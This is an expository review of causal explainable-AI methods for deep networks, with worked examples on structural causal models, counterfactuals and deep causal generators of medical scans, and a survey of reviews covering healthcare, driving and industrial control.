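# Causal Methods for Explaining Deep Learning in Healthcare, Driving and Industrial Control

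## What it means to explain a network's decision causally

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research into methods for showing people why a model gave a particular output. Much of it concerns deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from examples. These networks now analyze medical scans, predict which hospital patients will deteriorate, steer cars and monitor industrial plants for faults. Common explanation methods show which parts of an input are associated with an output. Causal methods also examine what would have happened to the output, or to the patient, road or plant, if something had been different.

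What caused the network's output is a different question from what causes the outcome in the world, and a correct answer to one can be badly wrong for the other. Distinguishing them requires a few formal tools, most of which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### Black boxes and the usual tools

A deep network is a black box even to someone who can inspect every number in it. Zednik and Boelsen (2020) point out in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that programmers choose the procedure by which a network learns, but not the values that procedure produces. Those values are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to interpret, and they can encode unwanted patterns. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe deep networks for X-ray images that had learned to detect a metal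 token used by the technicians, and the token affected their predictions. The token is what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is neither a cause nor a sign of the disease.

Saliency maps are the most familiar way to explain a network's decisions about images. They colour each region of a picture by how strongly it bears on the output, so that a doctor can check whether a skin-cancer network responds to the lesion or to nearby freckles.

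Feature attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to one output. LIME, a widely used method, runs the network f on many altered copies z of the input and fits a simple model g to the results. It chooses the g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies, plus a penalty for complexity, where π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation. SHAP, also widely used, scores features by their Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

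A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes the model's output. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 article by Martens and Provost on a program that labelled websites as adult content. They explained a label with a set of words whose absence from the site would have changed the label.

### Seeing, doing, imagining

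Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. Driving in the rain can illustrate them. Rain makes drivers switch on their wipers and makes the road slick.

- **Seeing.** Given that a car has its wipers on, how likely is it to skid? More likely than the average car. An insurer could make money from that knowledge.
- **Doing.** If someone reaches over and switches the wipers on, how likely is a skid? Exactly as likely as before, since the switch does not wet the road. Rain is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and its supposed effect.
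- **Imagining.** This car took a wet bend at 80 km/h and skidded. Would it have skidded at 50? No experiment can settle that outright, because nobody can drive the same bend again at the same moment.

The first question is usually written P(skid | wipers on) and the second P(skid | do(wipers on)), where "do" marks a variable that someone has set by hand. The third asks what would have happened under different conditions, given what did happen. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) place ordinary supervised learning, which trains most networks on labelled examples, at the level of seeing. They also prove that, for almost all causal systems, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open. More data of the same kind do not help. A network trained on a billion kilometres of recorded driving might predict skids from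 wiper use very accurately without showing how turning the wipers on affects skidding. Answering such questions also requires assumptions about how the world works, and researchers disagree about how far data can replace those assumptions.

### Structural causal models and effects

A structural causal model (SCM) is the standard way to write down such assumptions. It has four parts: background variables U, which come from outside the model; variables V, which the model accounts for; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own background variable; and a probability distribution over U. The background variables are the noise, and represent everything about this patient or this road that the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

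An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. X no longer depends on its usual causes, so any change downstream must come from X.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented example to show how much the answers can differ between levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Resistant patients tend to develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give a drug to those who show it. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies; without it, 70 per cent of the resistant survive and 30 per cent of the rest. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not, which makes the drug look excellent. But forcing it on everyone would leave 25 per cent alive, while withholding it from everyone would leave 40 per cent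 alive, so the drug is harmful on average. At the level of imagining, only about 2 per cent of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, so the doctors were choosing well whom to treat.

The average total effect of X on Y is the difference between the two interventions, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) stands for the value Y would take under do(X = 1) and E for the average over the population. Often part of that effect runs through a mediator M, a variable that X changes and that changes Y in turn. Rain lengthens a car's stopping distance directly, by making the road slick, and shortens it indirectly, because drivers slow down. The two effects can largely cancel, which is a good reason to want them separately:

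- the natural direct effect, E[Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))], switches X while the mediator keeps the value it would have had under X = t;
- the indirect effect, E[Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))], leaves X at t and moves the mediator as though X had switched.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the direct effect holds the mediator at M(0) and the indirect effect holds X at 1. Both formulas can combine values from different worlds, such as drivers keeping their dry-road speed on a wet road, so they belong to imagining (counterfactuals). The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everybody, so it needs only doing (interventions).

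### One patient, worked through

In an invented example, a patient's infection status I is 0 or 1, and their blood pressure is B = 100 − 20·I + u, where u covers everything else that affects it. A network receives only the blood pressure and outputs a risk of 0.9 if B is below 90 and 0.2 otherwise. The patient has an infection and a pressure of 82, so the network outputs 0.9.

A structural counterfactual is a question about a specific case, such as what the pressure would have been without the infection. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) sets out Pearl's three-step method for answering such questions.

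1. *Infer the noise.* Since 82 = 100 − 20 + u, this patient's u is 2.
2. *Change the variable.* Replace whatever determines I with the constant 0, and leave the equation for B as it stands.
3. *Recompute.* B = 100 − 0 + 2 = 102, and the network's score would have been 0.2.

The first step ties the answer to this person. Someone who skipped it could only give the pressure of uninfected people in general. (In real cases the evidence seldom pins the noise down to one number, and the recipe then carries a probability distribution for u through the remaining steps.)

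Two other changes would have brought the score down as well.

| Change | Infection | Patient's real pressure | Pressure fed to the network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82 | 82 | 0.9 |
| Feed the network 95 | 1 | 82 | 95 | 0.2 |
| Raise the real pressure to 95 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 0.2 |
| No infection | 0 | 102 | 102 | 0.2 |

The score is the same in the last three rows, but the patient's state differs in each. Feeding the network 95 does not affect the patient. Raising the patient's actual blood pressure, say with a drug that narrows the blood vessels, is do(B = 95). This overrides the equation for B but leaves the infection unchanged, because the infection is a cause of the blood pressure and not an effect of it. A ward that judged this treatment by the score would record a success while the patient was still infected.

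The pressure reading is a model-level cause, meaning a part of the input that would change the network's output if it were changed. The infection is a world-level cause of the low pressure. It also affects the score, but only through the pressure, so its direct effect on the score is zero and the whole difference of 0.7 for this patient is indirect. The example does not show whether low pressure is a world-level cause of further harm, such as organ damage. Determining that would require an equation for the harm, which the network does not contain.

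Attribution scores are easy to misread as slopes or as measures of what matters in the illness. Suppose a method compares the patient with a reference person whose pressure is 102. Their risk scores differ by 0.7, and the method attributes the whole difference to pressure because it is the only input. This attribution is not a slope, since raising the patient's reading by one unit, to 83, leaves the risk score unchanged, while raising it by eight lowers the score by the full 0.7. It also doesn't measure what matters in the illness, since the infection gets no attribution at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both misreadings among those in published applied papers, along with the unqualified claim that a feature "caused" a prediction. It finds that no standard attribution method supports any of these interpretations without strong further assumptions about how the data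 arose. In the example, the pressure reading did cause the risk score, but we can show this by changing the reading and running the network again, not from the attribution alone.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes how a clinician might misread an explanation. A system flags a patient for sepsis, and an XAI tool gives low blood pressure as the leading factor. The clinician naturally takes this to mean that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the tool has only identified a feature that the model used. In the post's other example, an XAI tool called ReX, which looks for parts of an image sufficient to produce the classification, was applied to a network that detects a type of brain cancer. On one scan, the part it picked out matched the tumour fairly well. On another, which the network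 also classified correctly, it picked out the eyeball, which caused the classification but not the tumour.

Claims about a network are also easier to check than claims about the world. A network can serve as one equation in an SCM, with the score as its output. That equation is fully known, usually free of noise, and open to any number of interventions, none of which is true of patients. Chou and colleagues reviewed counterfactual algorithms that work with any model and concluded that they lack a causal theory and yield spurious correlations. This seems right about the world but too harsh about the network, because changing one input and rerunning the model is a controlled experiment on it. The criticism fits LIME better, because LIME's scores describe a simple approximation of the network.

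Sometimes an experiment on the model reveals something about the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats the change in a prediction after a change of input as, in itself, an association, but derives conditions under which it indicates that the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. The paper tests its theorems on partly simulated data. The conditions also show the method's limits when some features are unobserved, as with the infected patient, where the infection is never an input to the network and the pressure acts as a proxy for it.

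### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

"Counterfactual" has different meanings in causal inference and XAI. "Had there been no infection, the pressure would have been 102" is a counterfactual in causal inference. "Had the reading been 90, the score would have been 0.2" is a counterfactual in XAI, where changing the reading to 90 is the smallest change that produces the desired score. Shmueli and colleagues define both as if–then statements whose "if" part is untrue. In their account, causal inference researchers choose the "if" and estimate the "then", while XAI researchers choose the "then", usually a more welcome output, and search for an "if" that produces it.

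Shmueli and colleagues use hiring to illustrate the difference between causal inference and counterfactual explanation. Whether race affects an applicant's chance of an interview is a question for causal inference. Answering it requires assumptions that no one can fully test on the data, above all that there are no unmeasured confounders, and the answer comes with a standard error. A counterfactual explanation would be that a rejected applicant would have been invited if their CV had listed Python and AI. This requires a fixed model that always gives the same output for the same input. Researchers judge the explanation by whether the change is realistic, small and limited to a few features, and whether it still works if the model changes.

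Shmueli and colleagues add that causal inference estimates averages over groups, while XAI explains single cases. This is true of the tradition they discuss, in which researchers never observe the same person both treated and untreated. But the three-step recipe gave an answer for one patient, though only by assuming that the equation for blood pressure was known and correct. Carloni and colleagues use separate abbreviations for the two ideas and report that some researchers would rather not call the XAI kind counterfactuals at all.

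### When the model is the reality

How much the gap between model and world matters depends on what the model is for. Zednik and Boelsen contrast a bank's credit-scoring model with a model that predicts type-2 diabetes. If a counterfactual explanation shows that a higher income would improve an applicant's credit score, then a higher income will improve it, so they call counterfactual explanations in such settings "perfect guides" to causal inference. They call explanations of the diabetes model "imperfect guides" because the model may be false, and losing weight could then lower the predicted risk without lowering the real one. In their summary of the later journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Carloni and colleagues go further and say that the bank's model is reality itself rather than a model of it, whereas the diabetes model only approximates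 a biological reality.

Even in the bank's case, the explanation is imperfect. It changes the income figure and holds the other inputs still, but an applicant who earns more may have just changed jobs, and time in the current job may be another input. Carloni and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Karimi and colleagues that ordinary counterfactual explanations show people where they need to get but not how to get there. Working out how to get there requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. The bank's model determines the loan decision, but it only estimates whether the applicant would repay, just as the diabetes model only approximates the body.

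Experiments with feature attribution support the general contrast. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a known tension between attributions that are true to the model, which are computed by querying it on any input, however implausible, and those that are true to the data, which account for how features occur together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two on loan records and biological data. On the loan records, Shapley values computed by intervening on the inputs were the better guide to changing the model's prediction. On the biological data, where the aim was to find real causes, Shapley values that accounted for correlations between features identified more of them when the model was a sparse linear regression. However, with a different form of regression, the interventional values also identified the true features.

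For scientific models, Zednik and Boelsen defend a modest use of counterfactual explanations, which is to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by experiment. If counterfactuals from the diabetes model kept pairing weight loss with the absence of sleep apnoea, for example, researchers could test whether excess weight matters only in combination with sleep apnoea. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, likewise argue that XAI's contribution to explanation depends on researchers embedding its outputs suitably in a scientific research process.

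A clinical network can determine one outcome while only approximating another. If a hospital assigns intensive-care beds by risk score, the network's output determines whether the patient with a pressure of 82 gets a bed, and with a reading of 90 the patient would not have received one. But the network only approximates the infection, and does so from a single symptom.

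## What the published reviews cover

Review articles give some idea of how often researchers have put causal explanation into practice. Their counts depend on the databases and search terms the reviewers used and on what they classified as causal.

### Causality and XAI together

Carloni and colleagues reviewed the subject most directly. They searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Web of Science and the ACM Guide to Computing Literature for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "causal", a word beginning with "expla", XAI or its full form, and a term for AI or machine learning. They set no date limit but excluded preprints, theses, book chapters and papers that used causality only in its everyday sense, which left 51 papers.

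The search by Carloni and colleagues would miss a paper about deleting parts of a scan to see whether the diagnosis changes, unless the paper also contained the words "causal" and "XAI". They acknowledge as limitations that they searched only a few databases, excluded preprints and didn't follow up the reference lists of the papers they found.

Carloni and colleagues sort the 51 papers into three groups by how each relates causality to XAI. Papers in the first group criticise XAI from a causal point of view, mostly for relying on correlations. The second group includes only three papers, one by Zednik and Boelsen, and treats XAI as a source of causal hypotheses for scientists to test. The third group uses causality to build explanations. Some of its papers add causal tools, such as the do-operator, to existing XAI methods. Others compute counterfactual explanations from an SCM with Pearl's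 three-step method, and the rest argue that a causal model people can inspect is already an explanation. Carloni and colleagues consider the third group the most promising.

Their account of the first group includes the claim that nobody can yet provide causal explanations for AI. This seems to contradict the third group, which is full of methods for providing them. The two are consistent if the claim is about causes in the world and the methods are about causes of the network's output.

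Anna Rodum Bjøru's doctoral thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* (2026), gives a classification closer to this distinction. It is limited to post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training without changing it. Internally causal methods cover the direct effect of input features on the output, and externally causal methods cover the indirect effect of real-world concepts. The remaining post-hoc methods are observational.

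For the infected patient in the earlier example, an internally causal explanation would say that a pressure reading of 95 would have lowered the score to 0.2. An externally causal explanation would say that the score would have been 0.2 without the infection. Both explain the score rather than what will happen to the patient. The external explanation is harder to get because it requires an equation linking infection to blood pressure. Such equations are often only partly known, so Bjøru developed a method that calculates approximate upper and lower limits for a counterfactual answer when the causal model is incomplete.

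### The missing joint review

No published review appears to combine causality and XAI across healthcare, driving and industrial control. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) covers causal methods for interpretability, fairness, robustness, privacy and safety, but healthcare is the only domain with its own section. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions medicine and driving as fields that need causal methods, but organizes the research by data type (speech, text, graphs and images).

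Wiggerthale and Reich (2024) review work from several domains in *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*. They count a system as critical if a wrong decision could, for instance, kill someone, damage a person's health or interrupt the supply of vital goods. Health, digital infrastructure, energy and transport appear most often in the literature they review. They ask what people use XAI for, which techniques are common and how XAI could make machine learning safer, but none of their research questions concerns causality. They find that many applications aim at transparency and usability more than at safety. In response, they propose a three-layer framework (reliability, validation and verification), which they had not yet tried in real use.

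### Driving

The driving review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest account of testing. The reviewers searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore in September 2023. They combined terms for explanation, driving, and safety or trust, but included none for causality. After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers on methods and 17 on general frameworks, from which they selected 84.

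They use the word "causal" for what happens inside the software. They define an algorithm as interpretable by design if its design reveals the causal relationship between inputs and outputs. They also warn against confusing importance scores with causes, because people can often alter the scores without affecting the output.

Kuznietsov and colleagues' five categories do not separate causal methods from the rest. Going by their descriptions, two methods generate counterfactuals. One simulates alternative versions of a driving situation, and the other alters objects in the camera image. Three others rely on Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with probabilities attached. A few more are small experiments on the network, although the review groups them under heat maps. They delete points from a laser scan or cover parts of a picture, and record how the output changes.

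Their tables mark seven papers as including a user study. Three of the seven are among the five methods that use counterfactuals or Bayesian networks, so the causal methods have a better record of testing than the others. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and a user study does not necessarily test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning whether it matches what determined the output. The true number of user studies may be slightly higher than seven. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe in their text a human evaluation in which people found object-based explanations more persuasive than pixel-based ones, but the table containing that paper records no user studies.

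### Medical images

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 80 studies on a different problem, which is that a network trained at one hospital often fails at another, where the scanners, procedures and patients differ. Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one set of data for use on another, and its causal versions are meant to keep only the relationships that should hold everywhere. The review sorts the studies by task, by what differs between the hospitals and by causal assumption. The aim throughout is accuracy in new settings, and the review does not sort studies by whether they explained a decision.

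A network could remain accurate at a second hospital and still be a black box. Testing it there is relevant to explanation because a network that relies on a scanner mark instead of a sign of pneumonia is likely to fail where the mark is absent. A drop in accuracy can therefore reveal that the network relies on a shortcut, but not which one.

Abdelsamea and colleagues write the effect of switching from one technique to another as Y(T₁) − Y(T₀), where T may be a scanner, a stain or a step in preparing the image, and Y may be the network's diagnosis. They add that only one of the two outcomes can be observed for any image, and recommend statistical substitutes such as the propensity score, the probability that an image with given characteristics receives a given technique. This caution makes sense for scanners but less sense for preparation done in software, since anyone with the original file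 can prepare it both ways, run the network on each version and compare the results.

They also equate P(Y | do(T = t)) with P(Y | T = t, covariates), where the covariates are other recorded characteristics of the patient or image. The right-hand side gives the effect for one kind of patient at a time, and only if the covariates account for all confounding. For the whole population it has to be averaged over the kinds of patient:

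P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σₓ P(Y | T = t, X = x) · P(X = x)

In the earlier drug example, X is resistance to the disease, and the formula gives 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25, the survival rate if everyone takes the drug.

### Industry

Engineers used causal diagrams long before deep learning. Fault tree analysis, for example, traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Causality-enhanced system reliability and safety analysis* that such methods are hard to scale and adapt. The data-driven models that now compete with them are hard to interpret and lose accuracy when conditions change during a system's life. The review covers three ways of combining the two approaches: causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from data; models guided by causal knowledge; and methods that work on a causal graph. The researchers conclude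 that causal methods can make models more robust and transparent.

The causes studied here are mostly in the machinery. A graph showing that a blocked valve raises the pressure in a tank may explain a breakdown without explaining why a neural network did or did not raise an alarm.

Jiao and colleagues think causal discovery has had relatively little practical use in deep learning because it needs so much data and computing power. However, seven of the eleven software tools that Carloni and colleagues collected from the papers they reviewed are for causal discovery with Bayesian networks.

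Whether a Bayesian network is causal depends on where its arrows came from. Ganguly and colleagues place Bayesian networks on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, seeing, while Carloni and colleagues discuss several papers that treat them as causal models. An example with two variables, infection I and blood pressure B, shows the difficulty. A network with an arrow from I to B stores P(I) and P(B | I), and one with the arrow reversed stores P(B) and P(I | B). The two products are equal, so both networks fit the data equally well, but only the first correctly predicts that raising the pressure with a drug would not affect the infection. In many of the papers that Carloni and colleagues describe, experts in the field draw some or all of the arrows and the data supply the probabilities. In a study of manufacturing faults, experts listed links that could not be causal, and an algorithm searched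 among the rest. The causal content of such a model is only as reliable as the experts' judgement, and a close fit to the data is weak evidence for it.

*Illuminating Industry Evolution* (Rosário and Dias, 2025) includes the most papers of the industrial reviews but covers causal methods least. Rosário and Dias searched only Scopus, in June 2025. "Artificial intelligence" returned 689,969 documents, adding "explainable AI" reduced these to 5,496, and adding "industry" left 467. They then kept the 98 papers tagged with "Industry 4.0", "Industry 5.0" or "decision making". Elsewhere they print a different query, which requires every paper to mention decision making and so would not select the same papers. Both queries are broad enough to include work unrelated to factories or plants, so 98 is a poor estimate of the amount of research on explaining industrial systems. Their keyword analysis produced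 three clusters, on technical explainability, industrial applications and ethical or organisational matters, none of them specifically causal.

### Which networks, which methods

The reviews describe the following pairings. A dash means that neither Carloni and colleagues nor Kuznietsov and colleagues, who discuss the papers they review one by one, describe an example.

| Domain | Kind of network | Causal method | Review |
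|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Network that extracts features from CT scans | Bayesian network that grades pelvic fractures from those features and the patient's age | Carloni and colleagues |
| Healthcare | Image networks adapted from one hospital to another | SCMs, search for relationships that hold across hospitals, counterfactual reasoning | Abdelsamea and colleagues |
| Healthcare | Networks that read patient records | — | — |
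| Driving | Single network from camera image to driving decision | Counterfactual images with altered objects | Kuznietsov and colleagues |
| Driving | Motion planner, kind of network not given | Simulated counterfactual situations | Kuznietsov and colleagues |
| Driving | — | Bayesian networks for planning and for predicting pedestrians | Kuznietsov and colleagues |
| Industry | Convolutional network with attention, reading time series and error logs | Discovery of causal relationships between features | Carloni and colleagues |
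| Industry | — | Bayesian network that traces manufacturing faults to a root cause | Carloni and colleagues |
| Industry | Data-driven models of reliability and safety | Causal discovery, causal guidance, causal graphs | Zheng and colleagues |
| Industry | Attack detectors and learned controllers | — | — |

The row for networks that process patient records and the row for industrial attack detectors and controllers have no causal method. Two other rows have a causal method but no deep network, because the Bayesian network makes the prediction or diagnosis itself. The fracture system combines a deep network with a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network can show how the grade follows from the extracted features, but not why the deep network extracted those features from the scan. The gaps partly reflect the search terms. Carloni and colleagues would have missed a study that applied a causal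 graph to patient records without mentioning XAI.

The claims about trust are less well supported than the pairings. Rosário and Dias state in their abstract that techniques such as counterfactual reasoning and causal modelling "are shown to improve interpretability and trust", but they combine publication statistics with a narrative synthesis and measure neither. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that monitoring systems, which check a driving network's decisions as it runs, greatly improve perceived safety, although their table for that category lists no user studies. They are stricter about methods that are interpretable by design, complaining that many of the claims used to motivate these methods remain unaddressed because so few researchers consulted actual users.

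Carloni and colleagues report only that the developers of the fracture system and the error-log network believe their approaches make the systems more transparent. They also mention one pilot study that asked people directly. Its participants preferred causal explanations to other kinds when they saw them as charts, but liked them least when they read them as text. Abdelsamea and colleagues say that causal transfer improves trustworthiness, but the gains they cite are in performance across hospitals. Those gains might give doctors a good reason to trust a network, but they don't show that any doctor trusts one.

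## Medical image classifiers explained with generated counterfactual images

A saliency map can show that a network responded to the base of a patient's left lung, but not what about that area mattered. *GANterfactual*, a paper on explaining medical classifiers to non-experts, argues that such maps leave users to work this out for themselves. This is hardest when the relevant difference is in texture rather than an object's position.

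A counterfactual image is a copy of a patient's scan with one thing changed, such as the amount of fluid around the lung. A network trained to produce realistic scans, called the generator, makes the copy. The classifier being explained then scores both scans. If the score falls from 0.9 for the original to 0.2 for the copy, and the fluid is the only difference between them, then the fluid was a model-level cause of the high score.

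Researchers make counterfactual images in two ways. Classifier-driven editing changes the image until the classifier's output changes. Deep structural causal models start from a causal graph of the patient's attributes, change one attribute, and regenerate the image to match.

### Editing until the answer changes

The search has to stay among images that look like scans, because adjusting pixels one at a time can flip a classifier's answer through changes too slight for a radiologist to see. A generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, and similar codes give similar images. A typical search has four steps.

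1. Find the code whose image comes closest to the patient's scan x.
2. Move away from that code so as to reduce (f(G(z)) − t)² + λ·d(G(z), x), where f is the classifier, t is the score wanted, d measures how much the image has changed and λ sets the penalty for changing it.
3. Stop when the score crosses the classifier's decision threshold.
4. Subtract one image from the other to get a map of what changed.

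Many of these generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, used one called StyleGAN on chest X-rays. They moved the latent code in directions that each alter some feature of the X-ray, and observed how the classifier's output changed. They also developed EigenFind, a faster way to generate the explanations, and asked radiologists whether the results were clinically relevant. *Unveiling the black box*, a review of XAI for medical images, describes several other counterfactual explainers for X-rays, including a GAN-based one for pneumonia, and warns that realistic and clinically relevant counterfactuals are hard to generate.

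None of this requires a causal model of the patient. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) cites an early method by Singla and colleagues, *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, as closely related to causal counterfactuals but lacking any explicit causal structure. That structure isn't needed for a question about the classifier alone. However, the search may change several things in the scan at once, and the drop in score is then their combined effect.

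### Separating the disease from the shortcut

The main reason to explain medical image classifiers with counterfactual images is that the classifiers may rely on shortcuts, such as the metal tokens and scanner marks described earlier. Treatment can also leave traces in a scan. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse.

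In this invented example, a classifier detects collapsed lungs. The search from the previous section has produced a scan in which the lung has re-expanded and the drain is gone. Someone then makes two more versions of the scan, each with only one of these changes.

| Scan | Lung | Drain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Collapsed | Present | 0.90 |
| Result of the search | Expanded | Absent | 0.10 |
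| Only the lung changed | Expanded | Present | 0.75 |
| Only the drain changed | Collapsed | Absent | 0.25 |

The search alone shows a drop of 0.80, which a doctor would probably attribute to the lung. Editing the lung and the drain separately shows that the lung accounts for 0.15 of the drop and the drain for 0.65. The classifier would do well on a test set full of treated patients but miss untreated patients, who need it most.

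A higher penalty on change might have exposed the shortcut straight away, because a drain covers few pixels and removing it lowers the score with little change to the image. But a search can also settle on a large, medically sensible edit that removes the drain as well. To rule this out, the person running the test has to name the suspected shortcut and vary it separately, which classifier-driven editing does not do by itself.

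### What a causal graph adds

Deep structural causal models require the modeller to name the attributes from the start. In an example with invented numbers, the graph is age → brain volume → scan, and the equation for volume in millilitres is V = 1,400 − 4·age + u. A patient aged 60 has a brain volume of 1,180 ml, so u is 20. A network that scores scans for dementia gives this patient 0.3.

To find what the network would have output if the patient had been 80, we set do(age = 80), which changes the volume to 1,400 − 320 + 20 = 1,100 ml. The generator redraws the scan with this smaller volume and everything else about the brain unchanged, and the network scores the new scan at, say, 0.6. The three-step recipe gives an explanation in terms of age, although the network never receives age as an input.

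Setting the volume directly, with do(V = 1,100), leaves the age at 60 but gives the same scan and score, because age affects the scan only through volume in this graph. If age also changed the scan in another way, such as by altering tissue brightness, the graph would need an arrow directly from age to the scan. The two interventions would then give different scans, and the difference would measure how much of age's effect bypasses volume.

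Classifier-driven editing does not use the causal graph. Given a target score of 0.6, it searches for any small, realistic change to the scan that produces that score. The change might be a smaller brain, a slightly thinner outer layer or a smudge near the edge of the image. The calculation does not include the patient's age or brain volume, so the edited scan is not a picture of this patient at 80, even if it looks like one.

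The graph needs an equation linking age to brain volume. If that equation is estimated from people of different ages who each had one scan, it may mix the effects of ageing with differences between generations. For example, if people born in the 1930s grew up with smaller heads because of poor nutrition, the model would count this as an effect of ageing and shrink the patient's brain too much. The classifier's score for the redrawn scan would still be correct, but the scan would show a brain that ageing would not have produced.

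### Redrawing a scan with a deep SCM

Pawlowski and colleagues built the first deep SCMs that could work backwards from a real image to its noise, a step that earlier causal generators lacked. They replaced the equations of an ordinary SCM with networks. For single-number attributes, such as age or volume, they used normalising flows, which are networks that can run exactly in reverse. For the image, they used a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses the scan to a latent code z, and its decoder produces an image μ(z, a) from that code and the attributes a that directly affect the image.

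The decoder's drawing is usually a little blurry. The model treats whatever it misses as a second layer of noise, u, so that each pixel of the scan is

x = μ(z, a) + σ·u

where σ is the size of the pixel noise. To produce a counterfactual, the model infers z with the encoder and works out u = (x − μ(z, a))/σ. It then recalculates the attributes after the intervention, giving ã, and redraws the scan with the same z and u. If σ is constant, as it was in their experiments, this simplifies to

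x̃ = x + μ(z, ã) − μ(z, a)

The method generates two versions of the scan with a decoder, one with the old attributes and one with the new. It then subtracts the old version from the new one and adds the difference to the original scan to produce the counterfactual, which keeps fine details that the decoder cannot reproduce.

The first test used handwritten digits because the researchers could choose the causal graph. They altered the images so that thicker strokes were also brighter, then compared three models. The full model had arrows from thickness to brightness and from both to the image. The second lacked the arrow from thickness to brightness, and the third generated the image without using either attribute. When the researchers increased the thickness by 2 and compared the results with the correct counterfactuals, the average error per pixel was 17.6 for the full model, 31.8 for the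 second and 41.6 for the third. The second model made the strokes thicker but not brighter, and the third did not change the image.

The three models reproduced the original images almost equally well, with errors of 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5, and the random digits they generated looked much alike. The second model scored better than the full one on a combined measure of fit to the data, though the scores are only lower bounds on the true fit. A user could not have told from the quality of the images which model gave the right counterfactuals.

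Pawlowski and colleagues then trained a model on slices from 13,750 brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In their graph, brain volume depends on age and sex, and the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, depends on age and brain volume. Raising a person's age shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles. Reducing brain volume directly shrank the ventricles instead, which fits the data, since larger brains also tend to have larger ventricles. A generator without the graph could not distinguish shrinking the brain through ageing from shrinking it directly.

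The researchers judged the brain counterfactuals only by eye, since no correct answers exist. The volumes in their data were measured from the scans, and they accept these measurements as reasonable stand-ins for the real anatomy. They stress that any conclusion depends on a correct graph and no unobserved confounders. Dash and Sharma later built a GAN version, ImageCFGen, which according to Pawlowski and colleagues performed about as well on the digits.

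### Sharper images, and edits that fail to appear

To generate larger and more detailed scans, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, replaced the simple VAE with a hierarchical one, which has many layers of latent codes for features of different sizes. On the digits, they used each model to turn one digit into another. A separate classifier recognised the intended digit in over 99 per cent of the new model's images and 83 per cent of the older model's, although a heavier training penalty raised the older model's figure to 98 per cent.

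They also produced brain scans and chest X-rays, both 192 by 192 pixels. The brain scans used a version of the earlier graph that included the type of MRI sequence. The X-rays were based on the public MIMIC-CXR collection, and their graph contained age, sex, race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with an arrow from age to effusion.

The more powerful generator could fail to make the requested change, which is a problem when its images are used for explanation. Its latent codes hold so much information about the original scan that the decoder can reproduce it without using the new attributes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that this could happen even when the same model used the attributes properly to generate scans from scratch.

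To fix this, they trained the generator further. They first trained networks to predict each attribute from a scan, then adjusted the generator until these networks detected the requested values in its counterfactuals. The next table shows how well the networks detected each change before and after this extra training. An area under the curve (AUC) of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The "before" figures are calculated from the final results and improvements that the paper reports.

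| Attribute changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, brain scan | AUC | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Brain volume | Average error | 64 ml | 25 ml |
| Ventricle volume | Average error | 3.9 ml | 1.8 ml |
| Race, chest X-ray | AUC | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Pleural effusion | AUC | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Age, chest X-ray | Average error | 10.1 years | 6.6 years |

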